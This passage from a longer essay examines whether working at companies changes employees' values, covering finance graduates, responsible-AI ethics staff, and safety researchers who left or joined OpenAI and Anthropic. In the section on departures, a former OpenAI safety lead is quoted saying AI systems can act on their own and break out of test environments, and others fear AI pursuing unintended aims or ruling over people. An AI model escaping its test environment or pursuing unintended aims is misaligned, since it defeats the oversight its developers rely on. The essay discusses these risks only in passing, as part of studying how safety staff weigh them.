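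A better test would be to have the Frankfurt graduates play the trust game again, since the researchers already have their scores from before they started work. If their old and new scores correlated at about 0.5, the 221 graduates would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6.5-percentage-point difference in how much finance employees and the others changed. That is nearly as large as the gap between the two groups before any of them had a permanent job, so the test could miss a smaller effect of working in finance.

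## Ethics and responsible-AI staff at technology companies

Around 2018, large technology companies began paying people to raise ethical concerns about the companies' own products. Some test whether a system works worse for one group of users than another, while others write policies or review products before release. The companies call much of this work responsible AI. These employees are more like the pump engineer than bankers or business students are, because many of them worry about harm to strangers and work for a company that sells what they criticise.

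Nobody measured their values before they started, so most of the evidence comes from interviews. Three studies describe the work in detail:

- Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people who "own" ethics at their company, meaning that they are responsible for it across departments, or who had made it a personal mission. Their employers had more than 1,000 staff and were based in California or had large offices there. The researchers also drew on fieldwork and documents.
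- Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. They worked on responsible AI in jobs ranging from engineering to law and marketing, mostly in the United States. A workshop followed the interviews.
- Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The employers were technology and consulting firms with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars.

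### Who agreed to talk

These researchers approached people directly, whereas the bank experiments needed an employer's permission. Employers still influenced who took part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but fewer than one in six gave an interview, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

The people who agreed to interviews were probably those who still cared about ethics. Someone who joined an ethics team as an idealist but now mainly wants a promotion may have moved to a product team and has little reason to spend an hour discussing ethics with a stranger. Each person also gave only one interview, so accounts of their earlier views rely on memory, and Gioia admitted he might have revised his own memories. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what the job demands of people than of whether it changed their values.

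In Rakova and colleagues' study, companies had hired only eight of the 26 participants from outside to work on responsible AI. Seven had moved into the work from other jobs at the same company, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs. Years at a commercial employer had evidently not stopped these 18 people from caring about ethics, and seeing the products up close may have made some of them care more.

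### Launch dates

At the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, senior managers set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Product managers then controlled the time and money for all work before launch, including any test for bias. Ethics staff often saw a product only after the team had trained the model and the launch date was close. A serious objection at that point meant a delay, so even people who sympathised resisted it. Sam (a pseudonym, like the other first names here) said nobody was hostile, but teams would tell her they had to get to launch.

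Interviewees had better experiences when a team consulted them while it was still designing the product. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start and sent sensitive cases to a committee.

Ethics staff who object late also have to ask for smaller changes. Several interviewees described an ethical problem whose solution was not to use AI for the feature. A team might accept that advice at the design stage, but two weeks before launch an ethics specialist will probably ask for another test or a warning label instead. Groups at Rakova and colleagues' workshop, which also included academics and officials, wanted companies to ask first whether a system was appropriate and to let people at many levels veto it.

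Launch dates seem to narrow what ethics staff propose, but there is little sign that they change what staff want, since the interviewees still had the larger ambition and talked about it. Someone who makes only small requests for ten years might forget the large ones, but none of these studies followed people long enough to find out.

### What the numbers leave out

Product teams work towards a few numbers, such as revenue, clicks or monthly users, and these can determine what counts as a problem. Take an invented speech recogniser that fails on 3% of requests from most users but on 23% from the tenth of users who have a less common accent. If everyone makes the same number of requests, the overall failure rate is:

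(0.9 × 3%) + (0.1 × 23%) = 5%

The product meets a target of 94% success. Halving the failures for people with the less common accent would raise overall success from 95% to about 96.2%, while halving everyone else's would raise it to about 96.4%. A team that wants the best overall figure would therefore work on the accents the product already understands well. Ford's recall office made a similar mistake when it counted reports without considering how many people had died.

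A manager who sees only such figures can sincerely believe that nothing is wrong. Siva, a director at a large company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. His answer doesn't show that the job changed him, because his views before he took it are unknown.

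Ethics staff also have to justify their work with numbers. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than making it less engaging. He saw no proof of this during his three months there, and without it the company carried on as before.

The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed often had to express their work as clicks, new users or customers lost. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none. These complaints are evidence against a change in values, at least among those who agreed to talk, because they show that the interviewees still remembered the goals the metrics failed to capture. But several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees spent time trying to define a metric for fairness, when they might have done more good by introducing practices that were likely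 to help.

### Calling it a better product

Kate, a doctoral student who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, very rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams. She learns their jargon and offers to help them make a better product, because everyone can support that. Others talk about risk, and some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One person told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

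Kate's account is good evidence of tactical speech, since she knows which words she is avoiding and why. An email analysis like the one at the technology firm might well have classed her as an employee who fitted in.

It is weaker evidence that her aims have stayed the same. If she had come to care only about product quality, she would say much the same things in meetings. The difference would show only when quality and fairness conflicted, for instance when a flaw harmed people who would never buy the product. None of the three studies followed an ethics worker through such a case.

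### What business language gains and loses

The argument for speaking this way is that the engineers who can fix a problem are more likely to listen to someone who seems to be on their side. Unfairness can also make a product worse, as when a speech recogniser fails people with a particular accent. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, told Ali and colleagues that teams often feared a fairness fix would make their model less accurate, but that he had not seen this happen.

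Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, 106 of which used interviews. Many practitioners said long-term profit and reputation were among their main arguments when trying to persuade leaders to invest in responsible AI. In two of the studies, work on explaining how models reach their results gained support once customers visibly wanted it. Outsiders may not see some successes because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

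The argument against making a business case for ethics is that business reasons cover only some ethical problems, and staff gradually lose sight of the others. Metcalf and colleagues think ethics staff often limit themselves to what the market will allow, in companies that reward fitting in while "ratcheting down the capacity to object". They base this on their interpretation of what people said on one occasion and did not measure a decline. However, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) similarly concludes that appeals to regulation and product quality help AI ethics professionals advance their work but leave them little room to address anything else.

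Both claims can be true. Suppose an ethics specialist finds 20 problems a year, ten of which could also lose the company customers or lead to fines. If the specialist makes moral arguments, the company fixes four of the 20. If the specialist makes business arguments, it fixes seven of those ten and none of the others.

| Her approach | Fixed, of the ten that threaten the business | Fixed, of the other ten | Total |
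|---|---|---|---|
| Moral arguments only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Business arguments only | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Whichever suits the problem | 7 | 2 | 9 |

In this invented example, business language helps most if the employee can still use moral arguments when she needs them. That may be hard after a year of telling colleagues she is only there to improve the product. If she is also short of time, she may stop looking for problems she has no business case for. Her ambition would then have narrowed, even if she cared as much as ever about the people affected.

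Making the business case every week could also affect her beliefs. In the experiment on tuition fees, students who argued for a view moved slightly towards it. She might likewise come to think that fairness is always profitable. This would be a mistaken belief about business rather than a new value, but it would leave her with no reason to fight for a fix that loses money.

The original aim can also disappear without anyone changing their mind. Technology companies reorganise often, and James had three bosses during his three-month internship. If Kate trained a successor to look for quality problems and left without explaining that her real concern was fairness, the successor could do the job as taught and miss its purpose. Something like this may have happened in privacy work. *Minimum Viable Ethics* cites research that found privacy professionals' practices often satisfied regulations on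 the surface but did little to protect consumers.

### The risk of objecting

Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company and left because of the pressure. He expected to have to be the whistleblower if a serious problem surfaced around a launch, and he had no protection. Objecting could also slow a career, since companies promoted people for meeting launch dates and improving metrics.

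The risk was often greater for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a woman of colour, felt she had to speak up when something terrible was happening, but also stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported.

Someone who keeps quiet for these reasons is complying, in Kelman's sense, and may disagree as strongly as ever. In a study of software engineers cited in *Power and Play* (2024), Widder and colleagues (2023) treat engineers' ethical concerns and what they feel they can do about them as separate questions. A manager who hears fewer objections each year can't tell whether the staff have fewer concerns or have learned that raising them is dangerous.

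Years of unsuccessful objections can also wear people down. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners described feeling exhausted and discouraged after colleagues repeatedly dismissed their concerns about fairness or gave them low priority. The paper attributes this to cognitive dissonance between personal standards and the organisation's incentives. These practitioners apparently had not lowered their standards to resolve it, because people who no longer minded unfairness would have little reason to feel exhausted. Practitioners who had lowered theirs might not have volunteered for the study.

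Others stop doing the work. In some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said that many of their coworkers had moved to projects with more resources. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed left their organisations within about a year of the interview, though the researchers don't give their reasons. If the most committed people burn out and leave first, attrition alone will make a company's ethics staff less demanding.

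### What changed after 2022

Most of these interviews took place when the work was new. According to Deng and colleagues, studies from 2019 to 2022 often found that developers had not considered fairness relevant to their work, and that any testing depended on a few determined individuals. Studies published since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs, routine tests and regular documentation. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets. An ethics specialist in such a company may have less need to disguise her purpose than Kate did.

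These changes have not removed the pressure to put products first. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) examined four organisations, including Microsoft, that all had public commitments and formal governance. None openly rejected its principles, but competitive pressure could still push ethics aside. Because all four faced the same kind of pressure, the study can't show how much of this is due to competition, but it shows that having an ethics office is weak evidence that the office has influence. Five of the nine researchers behind the more encouraging review work at Microsoft Research, although they also report the problems at length.

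Practitioners also seem to care more about fairness than they used to. A larger share considered it important in a 2024 survey than in a comparable survey from 2019. But the two surveys had different respondents, so selection could account for the increase.

In one study in the review, Emmanuelle Vaast did return to the same people, interviewing 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought AI ethics had come to be treated as a more important issue, but this doesn't show whether their own priorities had changed. Still, a second interview lets a researcher compare a person's answers with what they said in 2020, without relying on their memory. Someone who talks about fairness in the first interview and product quality in the second has changed their language. To find out whether their aims have changed too, the interviewer would need to ask both times about a fix that would help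 people but cost the company money.

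## Safety staff who left OpenAI and Anthropic

People who have resigned from an AI developer no longer need its product teams' cooperation, so they have less reason to be tactful than Kate, the ethics specialist. Several have published their reasons for leaving. Most worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies sell advanced AI, warn that it could be extremely dangerous, and employ people to make it safer. Commercial work might weaken these employees' commitment to safety, or it might drive out those who remain committed.

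### Departures from 2021 to 2026

A breakaway group of OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and promised to put more emphasis on safety than its competitors did, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. In Schneider's model, their move was attrition at OpenAI and attraction at Anthropic, which gave other people who cared about safety another place to go.

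The next large group left in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May. They had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity. Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by late August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders.

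Later that year Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned after more than six years. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI was also disbanding his team. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and objected to its advertising plans in a New York Times essay. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in the same week. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving by July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes his departure as part of a wider shake-up of the company's leadership.

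Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September with a post on X that reached more than 100 million people. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. At both companies he worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, rather than on safety. He considered moving to a safety job before he quit, but according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he felt that even safety work at Anthropic would make him "complicit in the race".

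More staff left after Coxon. In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. Around the start of December another OpenAI researcher, Vie McCoy, left to work full time on a campaign for humans and AI to develop together. Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*, a Hindi newspaper report, says that McCoy had come to feel that working at OpenAI did nothing to prevent the outcome McCoy feared, in which machines rule and people have no say in their future.

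### What the leavers say has changed

Safety staff who leave may say that the company has changed, that they have changed, or that they have learned something. Only a change in the person who left would be direct evidence that the job altered someone's values, but that person may not know which of these happened. If a researcher's standards rise while her employer's stay the same, the employer may seem to her to be getting worse.

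| | About the company | About themselves | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety | | |
| Hitzig, 2026 | It had stopped asking the questions she came to work on | | She realised this slowly |
| Sharma, 2026 | It was under constant pressure to set aside what matters most | He found it hard to act on his values | |
| Coxon, 2026 | Both companies were racing | He grew more worried | AI advanced faster than he had expected |
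| Robinson, 2026 | Its approach to safety had not kept up with its models | | AI systems could now act in the world |

Part of Hitzig's complaint is easy to check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that advertising would be a "last resort", but by February 2026 he was defending it as a way to keep ChatGPT free for some users. OpenAI had either dropped a stated commitment or run out of other options. As with an individual employee, the change in behaviour doesn't show whether the company's underlying priorities had changed. Hitzig described her view of OpenAI as a "slow realization", so she may partly have been correcting what she believed about the company when she joined.

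Robinson's account is different because he thinks the technology changed while the company stayed the same. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he says OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they arose worked well for chatbots. He thinks it is far too careless for systems that can act on their own and break out of test environments, and he wants the layers of backup that airports and nuclear power stations have. He may have believed throughout that the company should take as much care as the danger requires.

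OpenAI disputes his conclusion. It said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

Coxon worked in commodity trading before he joined OpenAI. He became more concerned about AI while he was helping to build it, which does not fit the usual worry about commercial employers. He may have cared about human survival just as much when he started, and only his beliefs about the danger may have changed, since he saw models improve at mathematics faster than he had expected.

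He also criticised the two companies for different things. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the stakes, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected rivals to be less responsible. If he is right, OpenAI's staff are mistaken about the danger, while Anthropic's staff understand it but have a reason to carry on, so neither group need have lost any concern for other people.

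Coxon told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* likewise stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure, not fake.

### Sharma's letter

Sharma came closest to describing a change in himself. In a letter to his colleagues, reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both "within myself" and in the organisation and society.

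This describes acting against one's values rather than losing them. The pump engineer would be in the same position if she approved a release she disagreed with and felt bad about it afterwards. Sharma gave no example of what he had done or failed to do, so it is unclear from the letter how far his actions departed from his values. He ended it with a poem by William Stafford about following a thread that stays the same while everything around it changes, which suggests he saw his purpose as constant.

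The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took the letter to suggest that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. Global News reported that he left over fears for the world, while Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that he hadn't specified his reasons.

Sharma wrote in his letter that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not say that the company had got worse, and the pressures could have been just as strong on his first day. He also praised his colleagues' integrity and kindness, said he had achieved what he came to do, and hoped to study poetry. He had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, which might show whether he thought the company was changing, but confidentiality agreements prevented him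 from sharing them.

The documents also help establish when a leaver's opinions changed, since, as with Lieberman's foremen, they may have changed only after the job ended. Sharma, Coxon and Leike all disagreed with their employers before leaving. Sharma had put his concerns in writing, Coxon had raised his with managers at Anthropic, and Leike had clashed with OpenAI's leaders over priorities.

None of the five people in the table says they came to care less about safety. But someone who did would have little reason to resign over it, and even less reason to publish an essay about it.

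### Vesting

AI developers pay their staff partly in equity in the company, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages after set periods of work. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic employees had to stay six months before their stock vested, and Coxon left after four months.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new employee's $4.8 million grant builds up at $100,000 a month for four years, but nothing vests until the end of the sixth month.

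| Leaves at the end of | Equity kept | Extra equity from staying two months longer |
|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Month 6 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Month 8 | $800,000 | $200,000 |

An employee whose stock vests in month six has a strong reason to stay until then, even after deciding to quit in month four. A resignation just after a vesting date is therefore weak evidence of when the person decided to leave, while one just before it suggests that they felt unable to wait. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work, presumably with their stock vested. They may have been as troubled as Coxon, but the timing of their departures doesn't show it.

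Coxon's early exit is also evidence against the suspicion that warnings like his are meant to advertise how powerful the product is. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. But his sacrifice is hard to judge because he still held equity in OpenAI and has not disclosed how much. Giving up a large sum is easier for someone who is already rich.

He was asked about that equity at Stanford University in November. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he agreed it was "blood money" but said he liked money and wouldn't give it up. A few days later, after people mocked him on social media, he promised to donate all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The criticism may have persuaded him, or it may just have made keeping the money too embarrassing. His values are unlikely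 to have reversed as quickly as his stated commitment.

Equity could also cause a wave of resignations that has little to do with ethics. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and most of Coxon's former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Once they can, more of them will be able to afford to leave. Some may go because of long-standing doubts about safety, and others because they no longer need a job.

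People who stay for the money may also have unselfish reasons. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and an employee who plans to do something similar could see each extra month of work as more money for charity. It would be hard to tell that employee from one who has come to enjoy being rich, at least until they can give the shares away.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

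Until 2024 OpenAI could also use equity to discourage criticism. It asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity. This threat was much harsher than an ordinary vesting schedule because employees had already earned that pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

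The news site Vox made the terms public in May 2024. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then told former employees that it would not do so, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the promise had been mutual. A year later, some critics were still complaining that OpenAI could prevent former staff from selling their vested equity.

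The dispute affects how to interpret the silence of people who left earlier. Suppose ten people left in 2023, six of them thought OpenAI was careless, and all ten signed. Outsiders would have heard no criticism and might have concluded that all ten left on good terms. The clause forbade criticism but not praise, so signers' public comments would also have seemed more favourable than their private opinions. An increase in criticism from leavers after May 2024 may therefore mean only that people were freer to speak, not that the company had become worse or its staff more principled.

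### How many people left

The most useful count of safety staff comes from Kokotajlo, who estimated in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He was a critic who had already left the company, and his estimate depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. Someone who moved to another team might have stopped working on long-term risks, or might have continued that work there.

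Even an exact figure for safety staff departures would need to be compared with departures from the rest of the company. If half of OpenAI's engineers had left over the same months, the loss of half the safety staff would not be evidence of anything specific to safety.

Counts from 2026 are harder to use. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost at least 14 senior people that year, including heads of operations and product as well as safety and ethics. It doesn't give the total number of senior posts. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February, and noted that the reasons varied. Two co-founders of xAI quit within 24 hours of each other that week. Journalists report clusters like this one, but not the weeks when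 few people leave.

The public also hears less from people who leave without a complaint. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, left OpenAI in June 2025 because he wanted a fresh start, and that he said there was no drama behind his decision. He is known mainly because he wrote a detailed blog post about working there. A list of resignation essays would leave out most people like him and so overstate how often people leave over ethical objections.

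French-Owen's account also gives an idea of how fast OpenAI grew. It had about 1,000 employees when he arrived in May 2024 and about 3,000 a year later, so at least two-thirds of the later staff had been there for no more than about a year. Growth on this scale can change a company's culture even if nobody leaves or changes their mind. If the original 1,000 people scored an average of 6 on a seven-point scale of commitment to safety and the 2,000 newcomers scored 4, the new average would be:

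(1,000 × 6 + 2,000 × 4) ÷ 3,000 = 4.7

The scores are invented, but in a company like this, a long-serving employee could correctly notice that the culture had changed and wrongly conclude that her old colleagues had changed too.

### What leavers can show about the people who stayed

Suppose Kokotajlo's estimate was right and all 14 leavers had kept their commitment to safety. The 16 who stayed could all have lost theirs or all have kept it, so anywhere from 47% to 100% of the original 30 would have kept their commitment. More essays from the same 14 would not narrow this range. If some of them had stopped caring about safety and left for other reasons, the lower limit would be below 47%.

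Departures are limited evidence about the colleagues who stay, because people who care about safety disagree about whether to leave. One researcher may think that an AI developer will be more careful with her there, while another with the same values thinks that her work makes a reckless project look respectable. In September Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, but at Stanford two months later he wasn't sure he had been right to go. He thought he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back. He was as afraid of AI as before, but less certain about where he could do the most good.

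Two current Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said about the danger, and more than 1,300 employees of AI developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for ways to slow down automated AI development. Far more people signed that letter and stayed in their jobs than have publicly resigned.

Attrition can still lower the average commitment, as in the earlier example of a company with 100 staff. Departures at OpenAI may also have caused more departures. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Rosie Campbell resigned partly because the culture had shifted after several important colleagues left. She also thought she could do more for safety outside the company. Someone might have been willing to object as one of ten, but not as one of three. If so, losing a few people could lead the rest of a team to leave,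 even if the company made no further changes and nobody's values changed.

Not all departures are voluntary. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. It did not name them, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* cites a Wall Street Journal report that they were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had recently posted about AI safety. In September Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

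The three dismissals at OpenAI were not a punishment for raising safety concerns, according to a BBC report in KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling 'sensitive information'*. Whatever the reason, the company now has three fewer people who spoke openly about the risks, and a count of resignations would not include them. Their former colleagues may also post less if they doubt the official explanation, even if they are as worried as before.

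Coxon told his Stanford audience that AI developers talk about slowing down only to appease their employees and avoid a mass exodus. He meant this as a criticism, but if he is right, it also gives worried employees a reason to stay, because they would lose this influence over the company once they left.

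## Safety staff who joined or stayed: what their statements before and after can show

Employees who stay at an AI developer write no resignation essay, so the best evidence of whether working there has changed their values would be what they wrote before and after joining. Few safety staff have left a detailed record of their views from before they joined. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out his in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025, shortly before he started work at Anthropic.

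### Carlsmith's views before he started

Carlsmith had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he eventually led a team studying how dangerous advanced AI might be. His new job was to help design the character of Claude and the written principles meant to guide it.

He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals were building would destroy humanity's entire future. He believed that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that nobody had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. He still judged that Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He expected to be substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend.

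Carlsmith feared that Anthropic might restrict what he said. He and the company agreed that it would have to approve anything he published about his work there, but that he could write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he could no longer do the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

He also feared that the company might change his views, since his colleagues might form an echo chamber and his pay might bias him. As precautions, he had already published his main views, and he planned to stay in touch with people with varied opinions about AI and to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. But he would not rule out learning things that brought him closer to his colleagues' view of the world, because he saw no strong reason yet to mistrust his future conclusions.

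That refusal is sensible, because he was joining partly to see first-hand what he had been writing about from a distance. It also means a later move towards the typical Anthropic view would fit both his hopes and his fears. His post is also an imperfect baseline, because he wrote it after accepting the job and showed it to communications staff at both employers before publishing it. Like the police trainees in their second week, he may already have begun to adjust.

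Some of his statements are specific enough to compare with what he writes later. He estimated the risk, and he discussed a criticism he had heard, that Anthropic's staff overestimate how far the company will put safety ahead of ordinary business. He reserved judgement on that criticism until he had seen the culture up close. If his views on these points change by 2028, the cause could be working at Anthropic or two more years of news about AI. Former colleagues who stayed at Open Philanthropy would make a good comparison group, because they will have read the same news.

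Even a clear result for one person would be weak evidence about anyone else. If 40% of recruits moved towards their employer's views, one recruit chosen at random would show no movement 60% of the time, but ten would all show none only about 0.6% of the time. Even a handful of records like Carlsmith's would therefore be much stronger evidence than one. But people who publish such records aren't typical, because someone who writes at length about how a job might distort his judgement probably watches himself more closely than most new employees do.

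### Whether he should have taken equity

A reader objected to Carlsmith's decision to accept equity in Anthropic. The reader argued that someone who helps evaluate Claude's character should not stand to lose a huge sum if the evaluation suggests that training or releasing the model would be unsafe.

An Anthropic employee replied that owning equity had hardly affected their decisions. This employee had pledged half of it to charity and expected colleagues with far larger holdings to give to similar causes. Anyone who wants those causes funded therefore has nearly as much reason to want Anthropic to succeed even without owning equity. If so, giving up equity would remove less of the bias than the objector hoped. It also means that a person could favour the company's commercial interests out of concern for other people, and a questionnaire on values would not detect this.

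The same employee thought that friends, colleagues and even the choice of city did much more to shape people's opinions. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that this was a risk and that outsiders should find it plausible.

Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to take the equity for now and reconsider once he knew more about his role. He said he wanted the money partly to give away, but also for his own security and freedom and to help his family. His openness about these personal motives makes his reasoning easier to trust, but it does not reduce the conflict.

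### Who refuses to join

An anonymous forum commenter, apparently an OpenAI employee, described strong selection at the company. The commenter wrote that many people who fear AI could cause human extinction refuse to join, and that those who care a great deal often leave, largely because of stress. By this account, most of those who left felt sidelined or unhappy and chose to go, and the company had dismissed hardly anyone for acting on such fears. This is one person's impression, but it matches the attraction and attrition in Schneider's model.

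People who turn OpenAI down may go to Anthropic instead. Carlsmith was more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he preferred its attitude to safety and thought it closer to his own values. He acknowledged a concern that Anthropic was already hiring too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers better than OpenAI's. Choices like Carlsmith's could produce that difference even if working at either company changed nobody's views.

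The commenter also said that, as OpenAI grew, groups of recruits from Google or Amazon brought their old employers' cultures with them. In such a company, it is unclear which values a newcomer would adopt. A safety researcher who works among former Google engineers, for example, might become more like Google's staff than like OpenAI's founders.

### Two researchers who agreed with Coxon

Two Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon's warning but stayed in their jobs. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (ensuring that AI far more capable than people does what its makers intend) and was not clearly on track to get one.

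Hubinger was already at Anthropic when he published *RSPs are pauses done right* in October 2023, so he was still worried after almost three years of working for a commercial developer. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of AI. Hubinger is no less worried than researchers in general, but without an estimate from before he joined, nobody can tell whether his has risen or fallen.

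Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. Senior staff have usually been there longer, so one would expect the opposite if working at an AI developer gradually reduced people's concern. But this was Marks's impression, not a survey finding. Anthropic's founders were probably worried from the start, while later recruits may have come for the pay or the interesting work. Senior staff may also see evidence that junior staff don't. Either could produce this pattern even if every employee became somewhat less worried over time.

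Agreeing in public that AI is dangerous shows little independence when the company says so itself. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic lacked a plan is more informative, since the company had already filed to sell shares to the public and the remark must have been commercially unwelcome. Neither man was complying with a purely commercial employer. But both still work on the technology, and their statements don't show how they would act if a safety decision threatened the company's revenue.

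### Signing what the employer supports

Many more employees went on record in July 2026 by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

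The signatories' employers mostly agreed with them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports supportive statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta declined to comment and Google had not responded, although senior people at both had signed.

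An OpenAI or Anthropic employee who signed the letter was taking the same side as her employer. In Kelman's terms, she might have signed to please her managers, because she felt part of the company, or because she was convinced. Her signature would be better evidence of her own opinion if the company had opposed the letter.

Signing a letter can be stronger evidence that an employee fears a catastrophe if management opposes the letter than if management supports it. In an invented example, half of a company's staff fear a catastrophe. If management supports the letter, and 40% of the fearful staff and 15% of the others sign it, a signatory has a 73% chance of being fearful. If management opposes it, and only 4% of the fearful staff and 0.2% of the others sign, the chance is 95%.

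The wording also allowed people with quite different beliefs to sign, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signatories had to agree only that the world should prepare ways to control the pace of development, not that anyone should slow down yet or that AI might cause extinction. Some signatories' comments reveal more about their views. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Only 70 people had commented on the first day, so most signatories' reasons are unknown.

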